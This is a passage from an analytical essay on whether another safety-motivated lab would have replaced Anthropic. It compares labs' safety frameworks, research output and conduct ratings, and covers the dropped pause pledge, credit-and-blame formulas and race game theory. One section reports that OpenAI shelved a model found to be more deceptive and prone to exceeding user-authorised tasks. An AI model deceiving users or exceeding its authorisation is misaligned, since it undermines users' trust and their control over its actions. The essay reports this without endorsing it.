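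Anthropic's absence might have affected the quality of the frameworks more than their existence. The seven companies that answered the British request in 2023 faced the same pressure, but their answers varied widely. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, compared the answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. He thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's were the best, DeepMind's was much worse, and Meta's was far worse still.

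*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic was also the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. If rivals were trying to match Anthropic, most had made little progress by the end of 2025.

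Governments have since made frameworks compulsory for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine is up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic can claim some influence on these laws, because legislators could draw on its policy and the ones that followed. But a replacement that sold its models widely would by now have to publish a framework whatever its founders thought. One that sold nothing, like SSI, would fall below New York's revenue threshold.

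A lab that promises to publish a safety framework may not do so. Inflection answered the British request in 2023 and later signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that have not produced a framework. This is probably because most of its staff had left for Microsoft by the time of the Seoul summit. A replacement for Anthropic that got into similar trouble might have failed to publish for the same reason.

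### Published safety research

The best available count of safety research comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. He collected company publications that might help prevent large-scale harm, including work on interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI and other technologies, extended his list to May 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows these counts alongside the index's overall scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, and the scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

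| Company | Safety papers, 2023–24 | Safety papers, 2025 to May 2026 | Index score, summer 2025 | Index score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | 28 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 14 | 14 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 24 | 16 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1.23 | 0.65 |

Anthropic has published the most over the whole period, but Google DeepMind was ahead until the end of 2024. Anthropic's lead comes almost entirely from 2025, when it published 20 papers and the other two leading labs published nine each. The nine companies in the index published 127 papers in total, and Anthropic wrote 46 of them, a little over a third.

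Not all 46 papers would have been lost without Anthropic. Chris Olah had led interpretability research at OpenAI before he left with the Amodeis, and Jan Leike was running OpenAI's superalignment team until 2024. They and their colleagues would have gone on doing research somewhere. If, as a guess, they had written half as many papers elsewhere, the total would have fallen by 23, or 18%. They might have written fewer at a company that wanted them to work on products, and some of them might have written more at a university, although they could not have studied a frontier model there.

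The index's paper count gives minor and major results equal weight, and it does not count interpretability separately. Anthropic probably matters more in that field than its share of all safety papers suggests. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical problems. A replacement with no particular attachment to Olah's programme could easily have made the same decision earlier. Whether this would have been a loss is disputed. One of the index's reviewers argued that "detection is not prevention" and objected to relying on interpretability as the main safety strategy.

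The labs founded after Anthropic give little reason to think a replacement would have published much. xAI has no papers on the list, and SSI keeps its research secret. Without Anthropic, the main publishers would have been Google DeepMind, OpenAI and whichever small institutes could attract Anthropic's researchers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also fund outside research. Google DeepMind runs a fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year for safety research, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British programme for independent alignment work in February 2026.

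### Ratings of the labs' conduct

In the 2026 index, seven independent experts graded nine companies on subjects ranging from risk testing to whistleblower protection. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six subjects, and OpenAI came first in the other, risk assessment. The best grade was only a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

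xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, with a failing grade. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team. The index does not cover SSI, because it selects companies that have released highly capable models. The only safety-motivated labs in it besides Anthropic are therefore OpenAI, Google DeepMind (which no longer belongs to its founders) and xAI. They finished second, third and seventh. Meta, which nobody founded out of worry about AI, came fourth. With so few companies this proves very little, but founders' motives do not seem to guarantee good conduct even a few years later.

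Anthropic leads its nearest rivals by less than its reputation might suggest. OpenAI was 0.54 points behind in the summer of 2025 and 0.38 behind a year later. Google DeepMind narrowed the gap by about as much, while Anthropic's own score hardly changed. A race to the top would produce roughly this pattern, but so would new laws in California and Europe. The panel and the indicators also changed slightly between editions, so a shift of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence.

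There are two reasons to treat Anthropic's first place with some caution. The index relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a lab that publishes a lot tends to score higher than an equally careful one that publishes little. Also, Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute chose outside reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they criticised Anthropic freely, so the connection probably did not affect the ranking much. Stelling and colleagues, at a different organisation, also ranked Anthropic first.

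### Limits on military use

It is harder to imagine another lab refusing, as Anthropic did in 2026, to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the US Department of Defense. Anthropic lost the contract, and it sued when the department went on to label it a supply-chain risk. On 26 March a judge granted a preliminary injunction, which restricts the government while the case continues. The judge called the department's treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Dubach, and also found that the department had denied Anthropic fair procedures.

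Other labs that dealt with the Pentagon behaved differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI promised to supply military AI "without ideological constraints". Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon the month after the injunction, and some of its employees resigned. If the replacement had been part of a technology giant, or had relied on one for most of its money, defending a principle would have hurt a parent or partner with many other government contracts. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, so they could give up the contract without asking anyone. Musk had at least as much control over xAI but used it to do the opposite.

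Anthropic's record on military use is mixed, though. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers criticised Anthropic in particular for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. When interviewers asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

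A replacement would probably have worked with the military, as all the labs that reached the frontier have ended up doing, and it might well have accepted the department's terms. It is also easy to imagine a replacement that refused military work altogether, as DeepMind's founders asked Google to do in 2014. That lab would have had no contract to dispute, and it would have set an example of abstaining rather than, like Anthropic, one of working with the military within limits.

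### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

Other labs sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

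Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and by 2026 OpenAI was under as much commercial pressure as anyone. If it could still shelve a finished model, a replacement for Anthropic could presumably have done so too. OpenAI's decision also weakens the idea that only a lab like Anthropic protects the public from a reckless industry.

However, the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait. Refusing a government contract is a better test of principle, since Anthropic's product worked well and the customer wanted more of it. OpenAI also shelved its model while competing with Anthropic for customers and safety-minded staff. It might have been less careful without that competition, so the shelving doesn't show how it would have behaved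 if Anthropic had not existed.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

The most serious criticism of Anthropic's conduct is that it gave up its promise to stop. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* called the policy a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from a stricter set it recommends to the whole industry. Protection against theft by foreign governments, for example, has moved to the recommendations.

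The earlier record was better, though not perfect. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and introduced them in May 2025. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These failures were small, and the company deserves credit for reporting them. Anthropic made a more troubling change on 14 May 2025, the same month the stricter safeguards took effect, when it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision.

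Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic's staff had told some of them that it was. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change in policy as a matter of trust. He points out that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

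Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its recent models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not claim that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the hardest safeguards alone, since specialists considered the highest standard of security out of reach for now. Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

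Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a clause in the old policy had let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without similar ones. They think a company should be honest about what it will do rather than leave in place a promise it expects to break. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it does little to justify the old one. If Anthropic never made an unconditional commitment, it should have corrected the many people who thought it had, several years before it needed to change the wording.

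METR warned in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a cautious developer might then carry on, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new risk reports could provide this warning, but the company still decides what to put in them, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

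### Whether competition would have done the same to a replacement

Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, and according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped theirs. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready. In the second it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and in the third it made no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest level of risk with one to continue developing with mitigations. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do.

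One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The order of events does not really support this, since Google DeepMind's third version and OpenAI's revision both appeared in 2025, before Anthropic's change. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's retreat will encourage others to go further, and it may well do so, but its rivals did not need its example to begin weakening their own frameworks.

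Competition between the labs seems to explain the retreat better than the need to please investors does. The four companies have different founders and owners. OpenAI needed money from investors, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers could rely on large, profitable parents. If investors were the main cause, Google DeepMind should have held out longest, but it was among the first to drop its promise. A company that stops while others continue loses customers and researchers, and does little for safety if the others build the same thing a few months later. A replacement would have faced the same pressure, however good its founders' intentions.

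A replacement would also have had less freedom to refuse than Anthropic did. It would probably have reached the frontier later and with more outside investment, so it would have had further to catch up and more investors to satisfy. The same pressure would have affected its positions on regulation. When California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to focus on punishing companies that cause catastrophes rather than prescribing precautions in advance, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. Critics thought this a strange request from a company that warns of irreversible disasters. But one would expect almost any company facing a new regulator to make such a request, and a replacement's lawyers would have given it the same advice.

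Another reason to expect the same retreat, apart from greed, is that anyone who accepts Anthropic's founding argument, that careful labs must be at the frontier, has a standing reason not to stop when competitors won't. Anthropic relied on that reasoning in 2026 when it said that a lab that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. A replacement founded on the same argument would sooner or later have reached the same conclusion. Founders who rejected the argument, as Leahy and Bengio did, could have kept a promise never to build dangerous models, but only because they were not building frontier models.

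By the summer of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause if every major developer, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first. A replacement's leaders would very likely have said the same, and the remaining difference would have been how much the company disclosed. Williams and Freund know of no frontier company besides Anthropic that explains in a structured way why it has decided to proceed despite the risks, so a replacement might not have done so.

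## What a likely replacement implies for credit and blame

If someone else would probably have founded a similar lab, Anthropic's admirers have less to thank its founders for and its critics have less to hold against them. How much less depends on what the other lab would have been like. Let $p$ be the chance of a replacement, $A$ the value of the world with Anthropic, $R$ the value of the world with the replacement, and $N$ the value of the world with neither. The founding's expected effect is

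$$p(A - R) + (1 - p)(A - N).$$

$N$ is a world in which OpenAI and Google still train frontier models. If the replacement would have come late, $R$ has to include the years before it arrived.

Suppose that $p$, the probability of a replacement, is 0.5, and that Anthropic made the world 10 units better than it would have been with neither lab and 4 units better than it would have been with the replacement. The expected effect is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$, while an admirer who ignored the replacement would claim 10. If Anthropic instead did harm and both differences are negative, the expected effect is −7, while a critic who ignored the replacement would say −10. Anyone who discounts the credit because a replacement was likely has to discount the blame as well.

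The formula is equivalent to $(A - N) - p(R - N)$, so the chance of a replacement, $p$, matters only to the extent that the replacement would itself have changed the world. The table keeps $p$ at 0.5 and varies the other values.

| Case | $A - N$ | $A - R$ | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did good, replacement somewhat worse | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic did good, replacement nearly as good | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
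| Anthropic did harm, replacement nearly as harmful | −10 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Anthropic did good, replacement worse than no lab at all | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Anthropic did harm, replacement far more harmful | −10 | 16 | 3 |
| Anthropic did good, replacement much better | 10 | −14 | −2 |

If the replacement would have acted much as Anthropic did, Anthropic deserves less credit and less blame. A bad enough replacement raises the credit above 10, because Anthropic also prevented something worse, and it can turn blame into credit. In the last row, Anthropic did good but displaced a lab that would have done far more, so founding it was a mistake.

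These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. The formula is still useful for finding what people disagree about. If $p$ is 0.4, close to the earlier estimate, the first row gives 7.6 instead of 7. Being wrong about whether Anthropic did good or harm matters far more than being somewhat wrong about $p$.

There are exceptions. One forum commenter guessed that an average AI company does 100 units of harm for each dollar it spends and that Anthropic does 75. If an average company would otherwise have spent the money, Anthropic saved 25 units per dollar, and if nobody would have spent it, Anthropic did 75 units of harm. The expected effect is $25p - 75(1 - p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. So someone with these views would have to know $p$ fairly well before deciding whether to praise Anthropic or condemn it. (The commenter thinks that Anthropic makes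 things worse on balance, by adding to the competition.)

### The dispute over the world without Anthropic

The forum writer ValsTutor complained in August 2026 that Anthropic's critics often fail to compare the world with Anthropic to the realistic alternative, a frontier with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without that comparison, ValsTutor argued, showing that Anthropic sped up AI is not enough. ValsTutor doubted that the alternative world would have had as many safety evaluations, as much cooperation with the British government's AI Security Institute, or the hundreds of billions of dollars that people now expect for AI safety, but was uncertain whether Anthropic had been good overall.

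In the formula's terms, this is an argument about $N$, with $p$ set to zero. It is a fair answer to people who compare Anthropic with no AI at all. But if there was a reasonable chance of another safety-motivated lab, some of the evaluations and money would have come anyway, so ValsTutor's comparison probably gives Anthropic slightly too much credit.

Martin Randall, another forum writer, started a thread asking whether human extinction would be less likely if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic. Randall thought not, because OpenAI's leaders seemed less trustworthy than Anthropic's and other companies would keep the race going. However, Randall thought extinction would be less likely if Alphabet took over both companies. Looking back, Randall considered founding OpenAI a bad choice and founding Anthropic a good one.

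One commenter in the thread objected to this way of arguing. With three big companies in the race, two have to drop out before it can end, but only one would have to if Anthropic had never existed. The commenter said that removing a single company looks pointless only if you assume that nobody will do anything afterwards, as if the game had one turn, and compared this reasoning to that of a researcher who stays at a lab because an identical researcher would take the job. Another commenter added that a company in a race of two is at least 1.5 times as likely to win as one in a race of three, so it gets more of the benefit of its own spending on safety.

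Randall answered that one large company might be harder to stop than two half its size, and that the original question was about a freak takeover, not a campaign to remove labs one by one. That seems a reasonable defence of the question, but the objection still applies to the founding of labs. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded one after another, and the founders of each of the last three could say that the race would go on without them. Each may have been right, but together they turned one lab's project into a race among several.

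The formula can account for this if $N$ includes whatever a smaller field would have made possible. Suppose that having one fewer lab would have added 10% to the chance of an agreement to slow down, and that the agreement would be worth 50 units. Then $N$ rises by 5, $A - N$ falls from 10 to 5, and the expected effect in the first example falls from 7 to 4.5. But the extra 10% is a guess about what OpenAI, Google and several governments would have done, and there is very little evidence about that.

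In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin makes a more sweeping case against Anthropic. When a user told him that AGI was coming whether he liked it or not, he disagreed. He argued that the labs could not build what they want to build if everyone knew what many readers of the forum know, and that informing a fairly small number of people might be enough. He also asked what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have. In another thread, he wrote that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone's death sooner and more likely, and he urged its staff to stop working on capabilities.

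A commenter who replied to Samin saw Anthropic as a middleman. Without it, the commenter argued, investors would still fund AI research and researchers would still do it for the money, but at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, which would lobby harder against regulation. This reply would not move Samin much, as his question about dying slightly earlier shows. If almost any lab that succeeds will kill everyone, the differences in conduct between Anthropic and a replacement hardly matter, and $A - R$ is close to zero. The remaining question is whether one more competitor makes that outcome come sooner or makes the race harder to stop. People who expect a careful lab to have a decent chance of building safe AI will care about conduct a great deal. The disagreement over Anthropic's counterfactual effect is therefore largely about how hard it is to make AI safe.

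Samin and his critics could agree that the size of the speed-up matters. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a forum post from May 2026, quotes Zvi Mowshowitz asking two years earlier how far Anthropic makes the race "more on than it would have been anyway". He did not find "none at all" plausible. The post also points out that Musk founded xAI before Anthropic released its first Claude model, so Claude's commercial success cannot have drawn him in.

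Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has answered the narrower charge that people worried about AI should not have funded the company. He said the founders would have had no more trouble raising the money without him, and might even have got a better valuation. In most of the alternative worlds he imagines, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might still become apparent.

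Tallinn was talking about replacing an investor, so Anthropic exists in both of the worlds he compares. His claim is quite believable, given how much money later labs raised. But it doesn't show whether seven other people would have started the company, so it isn't a defence of founding Anthropic, though people could easily read it as one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of his 1975 essay, imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out, correctly, that another scientist will do it otherwise. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. Most of us do not take this excuse very seriously, but it is surprisingly hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences, as Glover broadly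 does.

Glover thinks the usual retort, "What if everyone did the same?", fails. A fair description of the scientist's act has to include that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job, and if everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if this one scientist did. He thinks it is more promising to look for side effects. The scientist could have spent those years on something useful, whereas the other candidate probably would not have chosen work for its usefulness. A respected scientist who accepts makes the work respectable among colleagues, while one who refuses on principle discredits it a little. Someone who spends years on work they disapprove of may also carry that bad faith into the rest of their life.

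The first two apply to Anthropic with some force. Its founders were among the most capable people in the field and would have done something else with their time. A replacement also leaves a position empty, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this related complication the Iteration Effect. If, say, Sutskever had founded the replacement in 2022, the full comparison would have to include an OpenAI without him and perhaps with the Amodeis still in it. Anthropic also made frontier development more respectable by giving people who worried about AI a reason to think they could do it in good conscience. A founder whom those people did not already know and trust could not have done this nearly as well.

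The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, is more sympathetic to the excuse. He describes a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Without her, a slightly less able doctor would have saved nine, so by taking the job she saves one extra life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. An altruist who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, and gives away much of the salary, emits no more carbon than the engineer who would otherwise have had the job. Nobody is worse off, and the people who receive the donations are better off. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

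Tallinn's policy, as he describes it, is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This is very close to what MacAskill's engineer does, and it works for the same reason, since many other people were willing to supply the money.

The argument applies less well to founders. A petrochemical company with a vacancy will certainly hire one of its applicants, but there was no vacancy for a safety-motivated frontier lab in 2021. The seven created the jobs that other people then competed for, so $p$ was much lower for them than for any engineer they hired, and a replacement could have differed from them far more than one engineer differs from the next. Even for ordinary jobs, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill and Todd co-founded, became less confident in the argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advised that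 people who fit a position well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone claiming to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis.

MacAskill also considers the objection that people who take a lucrative job for altruistic reasons may come to share their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their intentions widely, so that going back on them would be embarrassing. Anthropic did something like this when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in 2026, so the embarrassment was evidently not enough to stop it. An estimate of $A$ therefore has to describe Anthropic as it is now, which may differ from what its founders intended.

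Some people refuse to take part regardless of the expected consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Wei Dai, another forum writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to be personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and becoming biased in its favour. Those last two are side effects of the kind Glover has in mind, and Tallinn admitted that the worry about signalling had made him hesitate too.

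Glover objects to the principle because other people may be harmed when we keep our own hands clean. If Anthropic did make catastrophe less likely, a founder who stayed out to keep a clear conscience would have made everyone else less safe. But Glover separates judging an act from judging the person who does it. We can admire the honesty or the horror of killing that makes someone refuse, and still think the refusal was wrong. Anthropic's founders may likewise have made things worse despite being sincere and brave, or better despite being ambitious and quarrelsome.

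### Causes with a backup

An action can have a tiny expected effect even when it is obvious who did it. Philosophers know this as the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup that would have produced the same result. It is awkward for theories such as David Lewis's, which start from the idea that a cause makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing this, does not. The dictator would have died either way, yet the first assassin plainly killed him. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have.

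Anthropic's possible replacements include some of each kind. A researcher who thought about starting a lab in 2022 but took a job at Anthropic instead is like the second assassin, who never fired. Safe Superintelligence is more like Billy's rock, because its founders went ahead even though Anthropic had already filled the place. We can study what Safe Superintelligence did, but there is hardly any evidence that the researcher would have started a lab if Anthropic hadn't existed.

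Lewis's first solution was to trace the steps in between. By the time the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the first assassin. We can follow Anthropic's effects in the same way, from the founding to a team, from the team to Claude, and from Claude to a contract with the Pentagon. (The method breaks down for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is still on its way and would break the bottle even if Suzy's vanished in mid-air. Lewis revised his theory more than once because of such cases.)

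A replacement might also have come late. Suppose that rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The encyclopedia reports the common-sense view that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Likewise, if another lab was certain to come three years after Anthropic, we might say that Anthropic's founders caused a safety-motivated lab to exist three years early. In a fast-moving industry, those three years may be most of what matters.

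*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) assigns a cause with backups a degree of responsibility of $1/(k + 1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would otherwise have broken, only Billy's throw would have to be removed for the outcome to depend on hers, so her responsibility is 1/2. Billy's is 0, because his rock broke nothing. In an election won 11–0, five votes would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

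One definition of blame is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what that person knew or ought to have known. Suppose that in 2021 Anthropic's founders thought there was a probability $p$ that exactly one other group was ready to found the same kind of lab. Their responsibility for whatever both groups would have caused is $\frac{1}{2}$ if the other group was ready and 1 if no other group was, so their blame is $p \times \frac{1}{2} + (1 - p) \times 1$, or $1 - p/2$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.75. If they were certain that the other group was ready, their blame would still be 0.5, even though the expected effect of displacing an identical lab is zero.

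So the two measures differ just when the excuse that another lab would have filled Anthropic's place seems strongest. The expected effect is the right guide for someone deciding whether to found a lab, or for a donor judging how much good the founding did, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for the result. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. In Anthropic's case, both support holding the founders responsible, because they acted deliberately, knew that they might speed up a dangerous technology, and have controlled the company ever since. If Claude harms someone, Anthropic cannot excuse itself by saying that another lab's model would have done the same.

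Anthropic's founders also can't claim that they had no choice. Many philosophers have held that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* describes this as a standard assumption until about fifty years ago, when Harry Frankfurt argued that it was false. The founders are responsible on either view, because they could have stayed at OpenAI or become professors, even if another lab would then have brought about the same outcome.

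By the same reasoning, Anthropic's researchers keep some of their credit. If they discovered a safety technique that Google DeepMind would have discovered a year later, people can still reasonably thank them for it.

### Whether believing in a replacement helps to produce one

Founders' beliefs about each other may affect $p$, which so far has been treated as a fact they can only estimate. If each founder starts a lab because they believe another is bound to appear, that belief may help make itself true, in which case it is a poor excuse for starting one.

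*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, disputes the argument that a lab that would like to stop building AI cannot, because others would build it anyway and that would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so beliefs about the other side make no difference. They do matter in a slightly different game. Suppose that two labs each get 10 if both stop and −8 if both race. A lab that races alone gets 5, because its own system might still go wrong, and a lab that stops alone gets −10. Each lab now does best by doing whatever the other does. A lab that gives its rival a probability $q$ of stopping expects $20q - 10$ from stopping and $13q - 8$ from racing, so it should stop if $q$ is above 2/7 (about 29%). Two labs with identical values could therefore race or stop depending only on how likely each thought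 the other was to stop.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises a more careful model with a similar result. When firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both stable outcomes. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The model covers firms already in a race rather than the decision to found a lab, but it shows that the objection is at least coherent.

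The founders of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all assumed that others would build powerful AI even if they didn't. Each new lab made this look more likely to the next founders. Glover calls this kind of side effect a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

But founders who say that someone else will do it may expect either a lab as careful as their own or a worse one. They have less reason to start a lab if they expect an equally careful one, since a good replacement makes $A - R$ small. The belief that someone worse will get there first encourages them to start one, and Altman, Musk and Amodei all expressed that belief. Some people now defend Anthropic by saying that a similar lab would have appeared anyway, but its founders would have had less reason to start it if they had believed that.

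The belief that someone worse would build AI was also largely true by the end of 2020, regardless of what Anthropic's founders thought. OpenAI had released GPT-3 and Google was training large models of its own, and neither would have stopped if Anthropic's founders had gone into academia instead. The belief was much less clearly true in 2010, when few investors cared about AI. The objection is therefore stronger against the founding of earlier labs than against the founding of Anthropic, which fits Randall's verdict that OpenAI was a mistake and Anthropic was not.

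Leahy and Bengio could see the race as clearly as anyone and chose not to build frontier models, so belief in the race was not enough by itself to make people build them. Worried people probably used that belief to justify what their ambition and quarrels already inclined them to do. Without it, someone like Amodei would have found it much harder to justify to himself and his recruits building the thing they feared.

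A stronger version of the objection is that founders should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. It comes from functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as settling what every sufficiently similar agent will choose. If all the worried researchers in 2021 had been similar enough, refusing would have meant that none of them founded a lab, and $p$ would have fallen to nearly zero. Tallinn accepted that his investment was open to fair criticism on these grounds. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, did not accept that the theory applies to people. He suspects that human decisions are hardly correlated at all, because people differ in their appetite for risk, ethics and opinions of each other. The founders' choices support his view, since the same worry led Sutskever to stay at OpenAI, the Amodeis to leave it, and Leahy to start a small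 company that stayed behind the frontier.

The formula can also include ordinary influence as an extra term. If founding Anthropic raised the probability of one further lab by 20 percentage points, and that lab made the world 10 units worse, the expected effect in the first example would fall from 7 to 5. It would fall further if that lab encouraged others in turn.

A lab that stopped could also influence its rivals. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that a company that really stopped would give rivals a hard-to-ignore signal that coordination might be possible, though it concedes that they probably would not follow. Glover thought that a refusal matters more when it comes from someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, and Anthropic is now far more prominent than it was in 2021. A few unknown researchers who declined to start a lab that year would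 have changed almost nobody's mind about whether the race could stop. If Anthropic stopped in 2026, everyone in the industry would notice, so its founders would have a harder time arguing that their choice makes no difference.
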